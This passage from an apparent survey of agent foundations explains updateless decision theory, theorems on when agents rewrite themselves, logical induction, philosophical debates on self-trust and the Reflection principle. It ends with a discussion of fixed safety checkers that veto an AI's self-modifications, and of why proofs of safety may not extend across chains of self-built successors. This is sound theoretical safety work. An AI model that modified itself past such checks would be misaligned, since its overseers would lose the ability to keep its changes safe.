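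A causal or evidential agent takes it as given that the coin landed heads. Paying now costs $10 and gains nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares the two responses as it would have before the toss. Paying on heads has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays.

The other two agents would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the evidential agent would commit itself at any time before learning how the coin landed. The causal agent would commit itself only before Omega examines it, because after that its commitment can't affect Omega's prediction. So a causal agent that rewrites itself doesn't necessarily become updateless. It has a reason to allow only for predictions that Omega makes after the rewrite.

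In the first version of the rule, UDT 1.0, the agent's action on seeing the observation o is

π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here π\* is the agent's policy, which gives an action for every observation o, and u is its utility, which measures how good an outcome is. E(u | π\*(o) = a) is the utility the agent expects if its response to o is a, and "argmaxₐ" selects the action with the highest expected utility. An evidential agent uses almost the same formula but also conditions on having observed o. A UDT 1.0 agent calculates E from its prior beliefs, so the possibility of tails still affects its choice after the coin has landed heads.

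The agent can still learn from observations, since it may respond differently to different ones. Dai gives the example of an agent that watches someone draw balls from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After two red balls have been drawn, the agent says 3/8, as would someone who updated their beliefs in the ordinary way.

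People disagree about whether one should pay in counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong, the answer people find natural depends on how the problem is described. Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly, while Nesov observed that the slogan "rationalists should win" might favour keeping the money.

A symmetrical version makes refusal look worse. Suppose Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $90 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while one that never pays gets nothing. The case for paying no longer requires weighing a real loss against a gain in a world that didn't come about. But someone who shares Gibbard and Harper's view can still reply that the $100 is a reward for what the agent would have done, and that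 paying now doesn't affect whether the agent gets it.

One compromise is to accept what the updateless agent does without accepting the usual reason for it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the reason to pay is something like cooperation with one's past self, which is separate from what decision theory should prescribe for the present choice.

### Failing to coordinate with oneself

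UDT 1.0 considers one response at a time, and Dai noticed that this can go wrong when several responses need to be coordinated. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses different buttons. It remembers these rules throughout.

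The best policy is to press green both times. But suppose the agent believes that its other self will press red with probability 80%. Pressing green is then worth 20% of $10, or $2, and pressing red is worth 80% of $5, or $4, so it presses red. By the same reasoning it presses red the other time too, which confirms its belief, and it gets $5. It would press green only if it thought its other self was less than two-thirds likely to press red.

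The failure occurs only if the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked exactly the same, the agent would be choosing one response for both, and it would press green. The failure can also occur without erased memories. In LessWrong's version, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using UDT 1.0 can end up choosing the $10.

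Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the entire policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π E(u | π\* = π).

The agent compares complete policies, such as "green both times", and picks the best. McAllister (2011) describes this as an algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent first calculates the expected utility of every possible way of matching responses to inputs, without looking at its own input. Then it looks up the response that the best policy gives to the input it received. If it remembers which policy was best, it never has to calculate expected utility again.

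### Self-modification as a change to a table

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of different decision algorithms. Without one, he could show reflective inconsistency only in particular problems. Demski and colleagues give a simple framework that compares policies.

A policy is a table with one row for each observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force particular entries into other rows. Suppose a plant's controller has one row for the morning and one for the evening. The morning entry may be "solder the circuits so that the valve is shut this evening", while the evening entry is "open the valve".

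We can find out what this policy does by removing the self-modification. We replace the soldering with an action that looks identical from outside, such as pretending to solder, and write "shut the valve" in the evening row. If the table still contains self-modifications, we remove them in the same way. The resulting table, called the effective policy, produces the same outward behaviour as the original without any self-modification.

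The framework requires every policy to have exactly one effective policy. This excludes, for example, a policy whose morning action rewrites the evening row and whose evening action rewrites the morning row, because the result depends on which action we remove first. Self-modifications must also always succeed, and they can't depend on the existing table's contents.

An environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves, so every theorem of this kind needs an assumption that the problem is fair. The simplest such assumption, Policy Fairness, is that an agent expects the same utility from any two policies that have the same effective policy. Under this assumption, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

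Policy Fairness also excludes many ordinary reasons for changing a program. A real controller might benefit from a change that made it run faster or use less memory, even if it still operated the valves exactly as before, but such a change has no value under Policy Fairness.

### The first two theorems

The first theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modifications and, by Policy Fairness, is just as good. So the best policy without self-modification is at least as good as the best policy with it.

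The controller settles both rows of the table in a single calculation, so in the morning it already knows what it will do in the evening. Repeating the calculation in the evening would give the same table. The controller has no reason to rewire its evening self because it has already made the evening decision, so the result involves no trust between separate decisions. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust its later decisions without predicting them, and Demski and colleagues point out that no powerful agent could work out its response to every possible observation in advance.

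The word "strictly" also matters in this theorem and the two that follow. Soldering the evening row to "shut" is exactly as good as pretending to solder and then choosing to shut the valve, so the agent is indifferent and might do either. An agent with nothing to gain by removing a property might therefore still remove it. A designer who wants the agent to keep the property also needs a rule for ties, such as a small penalty for every modification.

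UDT 1.0 is a more promising subject for a theorem, because it makes each choice separately and may be uncertain about the others. But the example of the two buttons shows that it can have a good reason to modify itself. If the agent can press green the first time and also force its second choice to be green, it will do so, because this is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green without forcing the second choice.

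The second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each action it prescribes looks at least as good as the action the agent actually takes in that situation. The two-button case violates this assumption because pressing green twice is a better policy than pressing red twice, but each green press looks worse than a red one.

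Under both assumptions, an agent that follows UDT 1.0 never rates a self-modifying action above all its ordinary ones. Suppose it did in some situation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good as the policy itself. So by Policy Coordination, the agent rates the effective policy's action in that situation at least as high as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the supposition.

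Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem either. It follows almost directly from its assumption, which is in effect that the agent believes its own decisions are good, but the question was why the agent should believe this.

### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

The third theorem has the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 and rests on five assumptions about how the agent reasons. For the controller that might solder its evening row, these assumptions are as follows.

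- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modification changes exactly one row, which is not its own row, and the new entry is not another self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: soldering the evening row to "shut" is exactly as good as pretending to solder if the controller is going to shut the valve anyway.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the controller is certain that its evening action will be whatever UDT 1.0 selects.
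- Action Coordination: the controller is certain that the evening action UDT 1.0 selects is also the evening half of the best pair of morning and evening actions. (For this comparison, the morning action must not be a self-modification.)
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the controller expects at least as much utility from "whatever the evening half of the best pair is" as it would if it knew which action that was.

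Suppose soldering the evening row to "shut" is worth 7. The best pair of actions, running the pump slowly in the morning and shutting the valve in the evening, is worth 8. The proof shows that the controller has no reason to solder the row.

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then shutting the valve, which is 7, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. No pair of actions is worth more than the best pair, so soldering is worth at most 8.
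3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, some ordinary morning action is worth at least 8 if the evening action is "whatever the evening half of the best pair is". In this example, that morning action is running the pump slowly.
4. By Action Coordination, "whatever the evening half of the best pair is" can be replaced with "whatever UDT 1.0 selects in the evening".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the controller is already certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects. This condition therefore adds nothing, and running the pump slowly is worth at least 8 without it.

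So the controller runs the pump slowly and leaves its evening self alone.

This theorem meets the Vingean principle because the controller does not need to know in the morning that it will shut the valve in the evening. It knows only the rule by which it will choose, and it concludes from the rule that the choice will be good enough. A1 needed the soundness schema to approve A0 in the same way. Faith in Joint Argmax has a similar role here, since it lets the controller infer "the choice will be good" from "my later self will choose by this rule".

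### How much the agent must already know

That assumption is also the weakest part of the argument. Demski and colleagues themselves call it rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent needn't know its future action but must estimate that action's value as well as if it knew.

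An agent with limited time to think would often fail to meet this assumption. Suppose that with the pump running slowly, shutting the valve is worth 8 and opening it is worth 3. The controller hasn't finished working out which is better, and it gives a 90% chance that its calculation will favour shutting the valve. If the result would not change the value it assigns to either action, it values "whatever the calculation favours" at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. This is less than 8, so the assumption fails. If soldering the row to "shut" is worth 7.8, the controller will change itself by soldering the row, because it slightly doubts its own later reasoning.

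However, the assumption sets no upper limit on what the agent expects from its later choice. A controller that expected 9 from its evening choice, when the best it could achieve was 8, would satisfy the assumption and see no reason to modify itself. So the theorem also covers agents that trust themselves too much. All three theorems use the agent's own beliefs and goals as the standard, so a controller that wanted to flood the plant could meet every assumption.

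Another difficulty is that the controller must have beliefs about its own expectations, because the "best pair" is the one for which it expects the most. The 2013 work on probability and self-reference shows how to allow such beliefs without contradiction. Demski and colleagues think that using this approach would improve the theorem, but no program can compute the probabilities it describes.

The limits on self-modification are severe too. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could relax them considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't find out by trial whether a permanent change to itself is good, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

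### Updatelessness for an agent that has not finished thinking

The controller's doubt about its own calculation is an example of logical uncertainty, which Demski and colleagues prefer to call "computational uncertainty". Dai left the problem open in 2009, because his agent relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what would follow from each choice and he didn't say how it worked. Demski and colleagues want to use a logical inductor for this, but it does not fit UDT without changes. In an earlier attempt, Martín Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they don't consider very good, and it did not lead to a theorem about self-modification.

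One obstacle is that UDT judges every action by the agent's prior, meaning its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. An agent that acted as it would have wished at the start might be acting on nonsensical beliefs. It needs to act on what it has worked out since, except where there is a good reason not to.

A variation on counterfactual mugging shows when such a reason exists. Omega now uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega tosses the coin 20 times for the agent to see. Suppose all 20 tosses land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 21/22. The coin lands heads again, and Omega asks for $10.

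In one version, Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing these same 20 tosses. Paying then has an expected value of 21/22 × (−$10) + 1/22 × $100 = −$5, so UDT 1.1 refuses. It would pay only if the probability of heads were below 10/11.

In another version, the chance that Omega gives the $100 on tails is the overall probability that the agent would pay, across every series of demonstration tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after 20 heads now raises the agent's chance of a reward even when the demonstration goes differently. The coin is equally likely to be biased toward heads or tails, so UDT 1.1 treats it as fair and pays.

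The agent thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. More generally, the expected utility of a policy is an average over everything the agent might observe. If the agent's response to one observation has almost no effect on what happens after the others, the agent should respond as if it had updated its beliefs. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a poor prior does little harm.

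This requires them to define an observation. When the agent thinks for an hour, its beliefs change although it has seen nothing new, so they treat its complete list of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to every list of beliefs the agent might have.

UDT needs probabilities for sentences like "tomorrow my list of prices will be Q", but a logical inductor has no price for them today. On any day, it has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that spells out every price on tomorrow's list is far longer than any sentence that has a price today.

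Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution, which he calls Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. A sentence is small on a given day if the inductor prices it that day, and large otherwise. Traders do not trade in large sentences, so one can choose the probabilities of those sentences freely without making the prices exploitable, as long as the number of small sentences grows fast enough. Eisenstat uses this freedom to impose two main conditions.

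The first is that the agent defers to any later list. If it learns that tomorrow's list will be Q, its probability for φ becomes the price of φ in Q. The second is that today's price must be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

Pₙ₋₁(φ) = the sum, over all possible lists Q, of Pₙ₋₁(the list on day n is Q) × Q[φ],

where Q[φ] is the price of φ in Q. For the control program whose price was 39 cents and could become 96 or 20, the agent must give the two lists probabilities of ¼ and ¾. To keep the number of possible lists finite, the method rounds the prices, and the rounding becomes finer as the days pass.

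An ordinary logical inductor meets this second condition only approximately, but here the match is exact every day. Each day's price change is therefore an ordinary update on learning which list is the real one. This gives UDT the observations it needs.

The conditions still allow an agent to have absurd beliefs about itself. For example, it could be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The average would still be correct, but the agent would have given probability 0 to every change that actually occurred in its prices. Its small beliefs would probably contradict this certainty, because a logical inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's conditions are incomplete.

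UDT 1.0 also needs to know how much utility to expect from responding to a particular list of beliefs with a particular action. Sentences about this are large too, so the agent has to extend its knowledge of the consequences of its behaviour from small sentences to large ones. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions that might help. One requires the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. The other, which Soto proposed, requires an agent that believes "for all x, φ(x)" to believe φ(c) to the same extent for each particular c, even when φ(c) is a large sentence. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would allow a theorem like the third theorem for an agent with limited computing time.

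## The view that self-trust is accepted without proof

Demski and colleagues showed that a controller has no reason to rewire its later self, but they had to assume that the controller already expects that self to choose well. Several philosophers think a reasoner may hold such a belief without deriving it from anything else. They usually discuss a person who accepts a mathematical theory and wonders whether it is sound.

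One point in favor of this view is that no consistent theory that contains PA proves its own consistency, let alone its whole soundness schema, whereas an inconsistent theory proves both. So if M ever found a proof of its own consistency, it could conclude that its axioms were contradictory. Any good grounds for trusting PA must therefore be something other than a proof in PA, and the lack of such a proof does not count against PA.

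### What accepting a theory commits one to

The implicit commitment thesis holds that accepting a theory commits one to its soundness, even though the soundness doesn't follow from the theory's axioms. Halbach points out that a theory then has consequences one takes on by accepting it, as well as those one can derive from it.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who observed in 1939 that Gödel's theorem shows every system to be incomplete but also shows how to obtain a more complete one. Repeating the step produces the theories T+n and T+ω. The chain of agents described earlier went down this series. Turing and Solomon Feferman, who developed the idea from the late 1950s, went up it to describe how mathematical knowledge can grow. Feferman wrote that the axioms added at each step express "a certain trust" in the previous ones. He later described the process as finding out what someone who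 accepts the original system ought to accept on the same fundamental grounds. On this reading, a mathematician who moves from PA to PA+1 is making explicit what she already believed.

Each infinite stage has a label, which is in effect a program that lists the earlier stages. Turing found that any true statement of the form "every number has this checkable property" becomes provable at an early infinite stage if one chooses the label cleverly. Such a label has the statement built into it, so one has to know the statement is true to know that the label describes a genuine stage. Logicians therefore usually let a reasoner move to a new stage only after proving, at a stage already reached, that its label is genuine. According to Halbach, a reasoner who starts from PA can then pass through at least every stage below ε₀, the limit of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first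 infinite ordinal.

### Horsten's mathematician

In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) rejects the stronger version of the thesis, that it would be irrational to accept a theory without accepting its soundness. He defends a weaker version, that someone who knows a theory can come to know something further about it, such as its consistency, without justifying the new belief.

Horsten's argument starts from Crispin Wright's notion of a cognitive project, which consists of a question and a way of answering it, such as "What time is it?" and looking at one's watch. Wright thinks we may rely on what such a project presupposes if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and if any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions no more secure. His main example is the existence of an external world. Wright thinks meeting these conditions gives us a right to trust the presupposition but not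 to believe it. Horsten thinks that with some work one can earn the right to believe it too.

He imagines a mathematician who accepts PA without reservation but no further mathematics. She would rely on its theorems to build a bridge. Her justification for the axioms doesn't extend to their consistency, which she has never considered. She then reflects in three stages.

1. She notices that she believes each basic axiom and would accept any instance of induction that someone showed her. Arguing by induction, she concludes that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
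2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She can either weaken that commitment or believe that PA is consistent. She keeps the commitment, so she forms the belief.
3. She works out how to code proofs as numbers and sees that ¬□⊥ expresses what she now believes. She has acquired a belief about numbers that PA cannot prove.

Horsten argues that the reasoning in stages 1 and 3 does not already contain the result, because the agent can carry it out in systems that prove no arithmetical sentence beyond those PA proves. The new belief enters at stage 2, and she gives no justification for it there. But Horsten argues that she would be irrational to remain fully certain of every axiom while seeing a real possibility of a discovery that would show some axiom to be false. She ends up with the sentence ¬□⊥ itself, which Artemov's selector proofs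 do not supply.

She could also take the other option at stage 2. Horsten knows mathematicians who are not confident that nobody will ever find a contradiction in ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Such a person may accept ZFC a little more cautiously from then on, but her published work will look the same.

Horsten makes his claim only for consistency. Learning that everything PA proves is true would take a more complicated process, partly because the mathematician may have no concept of truth for arithmetical sentences at first. So even if he is right, A1 gets less than it needed. Knowing that T is consistent would let A1 rely only on A0's proofs that something never happens.

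### Declining the commitment

Walter Dean objects to the stronger version of the thesis, arguing that a person can accept PA and nothing more without any fault in her thinking. He calls such a position epistemically stable. Another example is the position of the finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite calculations. Many philosophers identify this reasoning with Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. The finitist can see that each of the theory's methods of proof is legitimate when she meets it, but she can't say that all of them are, because she would need a general concept of a function, which she doesn't have. She would also refuse stage 1 of Horsten's process, because its proof by induction is not finitist.

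Horsten accepts this. He follows Bas van Fraassen in holding that it is rational to believe anything one isn't rationally compelled to disbelieve, so the mathematician who reflects and the finitist who declines to are both rational. M resembles the finitist. It accepts each proof it has checked, and none of its rules lead it to make a claim about all of them.

Halbach goes further and suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people who accept PA quickly accept something else too, such as a structure that PA describes or a notion of truth for its sentences. With suitable axioms for truth, one can prove soundness by showing that the axioms of PA are true and that each rule leads from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. People run through this proof informally, forget the extra concept it used and credit the result to PA alone. Halbach would not accept Horsten's shortcut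 in a logic exam, and he notes that people have made bad mistakes even when formulating systems of logical rules.

He also gives an example in which taking on the commitment leads to a contradiction. It starts by adding to PA a predicate "true" that applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, and that respects the logical words. For instance, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true, and "for all n, φ(n)" is true exactly when every instance is. The resulting theory proves no arithmetic beyond PA's, and Halbach finds it reasonable. The next step is to add the axiom that everything the theory proves is true, and this step is then repeated. Every finite stage proves only true sentences of arithmetic. But all the finite stages together prove, for some property, that 0 has it, that 1 has it and so on for each number, and also that some number lacks it. One more round of reflection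 produces a contradiction, which commits a reasoner who has followed the thesis to every sentence.

A defender can say that the initial theory was not reasonable. Halbach grants this but asks what makes a theory unreasonable, and he thinks the question needs more examples. The series T+n causes no problem for PA, since PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and adding its soundness only adds more truths. But someone who accepts, for example, PA together with "PA is inconsistent" contradicts himself as soon as he affirms the consistency of what he accepts. The reasoner therefore has to tell which kind of theory it has. Halbach insists that the reasoner must be able to check any condition on the theory, so he does not allow the thesis to cover only sound theories. Horsten can answer that his own thesis concerns theories that someone knows, and nobody can know a false axiom. That answer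 protects the thesis, but it doesn't help someone find out whether she knows her axioms or only believes them.

### Whether a formal agent could follow the advice

M's designer could take Horsten's account as permission to give M the soundness schema for T. M would then reason in T+1, and the same question would arise about T+1.

She might try giving M a habit of reflection instead of a particular axiom, so that whenever M accepts a theory, it may also accept that theory's soundness. But if a program carries out this rule, another program can list everything M will ever accept. The logical closure of that list is a theory, U. Since U contains PA, it cannot prove its own soundness schema unless it is inconsistent. M would keep acquiring new beliefs forever but never reach "whatever I will come to accept is true", which is the belief A1 would need about a successor with the same habit.

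M can read its own code, but a human mathematician doesn't know which program, if any, describes her, so this argument applies less strongly to her. In Horsten's story, she is equivalent in arithmetic to a program that lists the theorems of PA. By reflecting, she can learn that her beliefs include those theorems, but not that she believes no other arithmetical statements. To conclude that she is that program, she would have to generalise from the finite number of axioms and theorems she has accepted so far, and she could be wrong.

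Cezary Cieśliński has proposed a route to full soundness that leaves more room for judgement. As Horsten describes it, someone who accepts a theory comes to hold that whatever it proves is believable. She can then show, for certain theories of truth, that their soundness is believable. From there she may accept the soundness itself, provided she has no overriding reason against it. Weaver's box rule let M act on "assertible" in much the same way. Cieśliński's proviso could stop someone from following Halbach's example into contradiction. A designer who wanted M to apply it would have to say what counts as an overriding reason, and a program for recognising such reasons would bring back the theory U.

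The advice is therefore more useful to the designer than to the machine. A designer who trusts T may add the assumption that T is sound, but she can't turn that permission into a rule that lets equal agents trust each other without limit.

### Deferring to a later belief

Van Fraassen proposed a counterpart for degrees of belief in 1984. His principle, called Reflection, concerns a person's probabilities now, P₀, and her probabilities at some later time, P₁:

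P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

The upright bar means "given that". If an engineer learned today only that tomorrow she would be 80% sure a valve will fail this year, she should be 80% sure of it now. Van Fraassen meant Reflection as a requirement on any rational person at any time, whereas the self-trust theorem for logical inductors describes only how certain prices behave in the long run.

He supported it with a betting argument. Suppose the engineer breaks the rule. She thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow she will be 80% sure the valve will fail, but that even if this happens, the probability of failure will be only 60%. A bookmaker who knows her opinions offers her three transactions, each of which she considers fair when she makes it.

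1. Today she sells him, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the valve fails. They cancel the sale if she turns out not to be 80% sure tomorrow.
2. Today she also buys, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if she is 80% sure tomorrow.
3. If she is 80% sure tomorrow, she buys back the ticket on the valve for 80 cents.

If she is not 80% sure tomorrow, they cancel the first sale and she loses 5 cents on the other ticket. If she is 80% sure, she loses 20 cents on the valve and wins 5 on the other ticket, a net loss of 15 cents. She loses money whether or not the valve fails, which seems to show that her opinions are inconsistent. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

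Critics deny that the argument shows this. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) traces the sure loss to dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person can violate Reflection and still avoid a sure loss, as long as her probabilities obey the usual axioms and she updates by conditionalization. This means that when she learns E, she adopts the probabilities she previously had given E. A person who updates in any other way is still open to a sure loss.

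Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* compares incoherent bets with inconsistent sentences. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they can't all be true however one interprets their non-logical words. On her account, a person is incoherent if she would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Someone who pays 60 cents for a dollar ticket on rain and 60 cents for one on no rain loses 20 cents, whatever "rain" means. The engineer's loss, however, depends on what the words mean. If "I am 80% sure tomorrow" meant that it will snow tomorrow, the first two tickets would depend on the snow and the bookmaker could no longer count on a profit. The engineer is therefore not incoherent on this account, and the argument for Reflection fails.

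### The drug and other counterexamples

*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) recounts David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to Reflection, which is the best known. Someone has swallowed a large dose of a drug that will make her confident that she can fly. We ask her how likely she is to be able to fly in an hour, given that she will then put the probability at 99%. Reflection requires her to answer 99%, but the reasonable answer is close to zero.

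A bookmaker could use the same kind of bets to take her money, so it would be sensible for her not to bet that evening. But he would profit from the delusion she correctly expects to have, and her present opinions contain no mistake.

Forgetting causes the same difficulty without any drug. A woman who has just eaten soup for dinner is certain that she did. In a year she will have forgotten this evening and will estimate the chance that she had soup from how often she eats it, perhaps one day in ten. If she obeyed Reflection, she would have to doubt today that she had soup, because she expects to be unsure in a year.

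In a 1995 paper, van Fraassen compared most of the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He restated Reflection without relying on bets, in a form that also covers vague opinions. According to Spohn, van Fraassen's answer was that one's epistemic self ceases to exist in such cases, so Reflection remains valid for the self that had the earlier beliefs. Spohn finds this strange. The answer also doesn't help a person apply the principle, because she would need to know whether her later judgement is intact, which is what she is trying to find out, before she could decide whether the later person is still herself in the relevant sense.

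R. A. Briggs proposed a correction for expected error:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D.

D measures how far the person expects her later belief to depart from what she would get by conditionalizing on true evidence. In the drug case, x is 0.99 and D is only slightly smaller. The formula gives the right answer once she knows D, but to estimate D she needs an opinion about her later self's reliability, which the formula does not provide.

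### Spohn's generalisation

Spohn replaces Reflection with a rule that works in both directions in time. Suppose a person has probabilities P and considers another state P′ that she may have had before or may have later. Then

P(A | the other state is P′) = Q(A),

where Q is whichever of the two states she takes to be superior. She adopts the other state's probability if she considers that state better than her present one, and otherwise keeps her own.

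For example, she knows today that her dentist expects her on Tuesday. If she supposes that tomorrow she will be confused and believe the appointment is on Wednesday, she should still believe today that it is on Tuesday. Once she is confused, she should defer to what she thought the day before, if she can find out what that was. Spohn thinks this deference to earlier beliefs underlies our efforts to fight forgetting, such as building archives. The drug case needs no special treatment, since the person considers the drugged state inferior and keeps her sober opinion.

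The rule gives an answer for every single change only if each one makes the person's beliefs either better or worse. Spohn thinks each one does, because truth is the only standard beliefs have to meet. He suggests dividing a mixed change into separate steps, but the steps can be hard to combine. Suppose someone will forget some things and then learn others. Beforehand, she can neither trust her final beliefs nor dismiss them. She would have to work out what she would have believed had she learned the new things without forgetting the old ones, and Spohn leaves the general solution open. A person with plenty of evidence but also signs that lack of oxygen is affecting her judgement faces a similar problem, as does A1 if it considers a successor with better instruments and a damaged memory.

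Spohn also limits the rule to empirical claims about the outside world. He considers the epistemology of mathematics a very different subject, so the rule doesn't tell A1 whether to trust A0's proofs. If the rule's backward-looking half also covered a person's beliefs about her own beliefs, it would absurdly imply that she knows for certain exactly what she will believe after an unfavourable change.

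Brian Hedden holds that a person should treat her own past and future beliefs just as she treats other people's. This would suit the naturalistic principle, since A1 could treat its later self and an unrelated machine alike. Hedden relies on the assumption that any body of evidence allows only one rational set of beliefs, so we should always follow a better-informed rational person. Spohn thinks anyone who assumes this has to show what the one rational starting point is, and he doubts anyone can. He adds that most of our neighbours know more than we do about some things and less about others, so we can't simply rank them as superior or inferior. Two copies of one program form the same beliefs from the same evidence, so they can compare themselves by evidence alone, but they also share any mistakes built into the program.

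### Endorsing oneself and being right

Horsten discusses a man who bases his beliefs on a guru's teachings simply because he assumes that the guru is holy. The man notices that he relies on the guru, continues to do so, and comes to believe that the guru is reliable. He has taken the same steps as the mathematician. Horsten denies that he is entitled to his conclusion, because he had no justification for believing the teachings originally. The mathematician was justified in believing her axioms, but in Horsten's account she need not know that she was. So the two may differ only in how they acquired their original beliefs, and reflection need not reveal this difference to either of them.

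Spohn's rule could lead the drugged person to endorse her own judgment both when sober and when drugged, with opposite results. While sober, she considers the drugged state inferior and ignores what she will think in it. An hour later, she may experience the drug as an insight and consider her sober state inferior, so under the rule she should ignore what she thought before. She applies the rule correctly both times. Spohn intends this, because he leaves it to the person to judge which state is better and treats whether she judges well as a separate question.

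Self-endorsement rules out a conflict between how someone reasons and what she thinks of that reasoning. Finding such a conflict is useful. The set theorist who notices that she is unsure whether ZFC is consistent learns that she accepts its axioms less firmly than she had supposed, and someone who believes both PA and "PA is inconsistent" can discover by reflecting that he must give up at least one of them. Finding no conflict is evidence of being right only to the extent that unreliable reasoners are less likely than reliable ones to endorse themselves, and some unreliable reasoners, such as the guru's follower, endorse themselves without difficulty.

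Outside evidence can help distinguish the cases. The woman who believes she can fly could test her belief by jumping off a low step. PA's consistency is harder to test, because a search that has found no contradiction may have stopped too soon.

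## The view that a fixed checker or testing is enough

Outside evidence can show that a reasoner is wrong even when the reasoner endorses itself. Some critics conclude that a machine doesn't need to trust its own reasoning. Its designers can keep a small, trusted checker fixed and let the machine change everything else with the checker's approval. Or they can let the machine try out changes and keep the ones that work.

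An example from an online discussion of the Löbian obstacle shows the appeal of a fixed checker. A robot arm in a box bakes cakes, and the box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. One module plans the arm's movements. Another vetoes any plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button or whose effects it can't predict. The cakes are poor, so the designers let the planner propose changes to the machine's own program, subject to the same veto. Suppose the planner proposes replacing a sorting method with a faster one. The puppy seems as safe as before, and it would be odd if the machine could not approve the change.

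The designers have reasons to trust the checker, and the machine can obey it without sharing those reasons. On this view, it was a mistake to ask A1 to justify the rule, because A1 only had to follow it.

### A proof with every change

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, made a more detailed proposal in the same discussion. Suppose a program is going to replace the function that chooses its actions. Checking an arbitrary replacement may be impossible, but the program can choose one that is easy to check. The program can sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever a state in the first could lead to a state in the second. The diagram is finite, so a computer can check all of it.

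For a controller of two valves, the groups might be "both shut", "only the first open", "only the second open" and "both open". If no path of arrows leads from "both shut" to "both open", the new controller is safe. The diagram may include arrows for changes that never happen, so the check may reject a safe controller, but it won't accept a dangerous one.

Steinhardt added that the program could use other methods, as long as every change came with a proof that it was safe. This would exclude safe changes that have no proof, but he didn't consider that a serious restriction.

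Benja Fallenstein replied that this is the obvious strategy and the starting point of MIRI's work. Steinhardt relied on the argument that the program accepts a change only with a proof that it is safe, so the changes it accepts are safe. Fallenstein thought the argument was fine but wanted the program to be able to use it too. The first machine builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The first machine can't examine the millionth, because a much cleverer machine will design it using principles the first doesn't understand. The first machine therefore needs a general argument that each machine builds only safe ones, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

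Steinhardt had also pointed to program analysis, which works well in practice although no method can answer every question about every program. Fallenstein answered that the obstacle affects even trivial changes to a machine that acts on proofs, and that it does not come from safe changes that happen to lack proofs.

They also disagreed about how much confidence a machine needs. Steinhardt found it unintuitive that human reasoning should run into the obstacle. Fallenstein agreed that it doesn't, but doubted that human reasoning is reliable enough. Suppose a computer runs a copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy makes billions of small changes to itself, checking each with careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy to end up with very different values, stop working, or refuse most of the changes because it couldn't be sure enough of them.

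If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of doing lasting damage, about a thousand will do so. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per change has to be about one in a hundred billion.

This calculation assumes that the machine can't undo its mistakes. If it can detect and reverse a bad change, it can tolerate a much higher error rate. Proofs don't guarantee such low risks either, because a proof about a physical machine depends on axioms about its hardware and surroundings. One wrong axiom could make every proof in the series useless.

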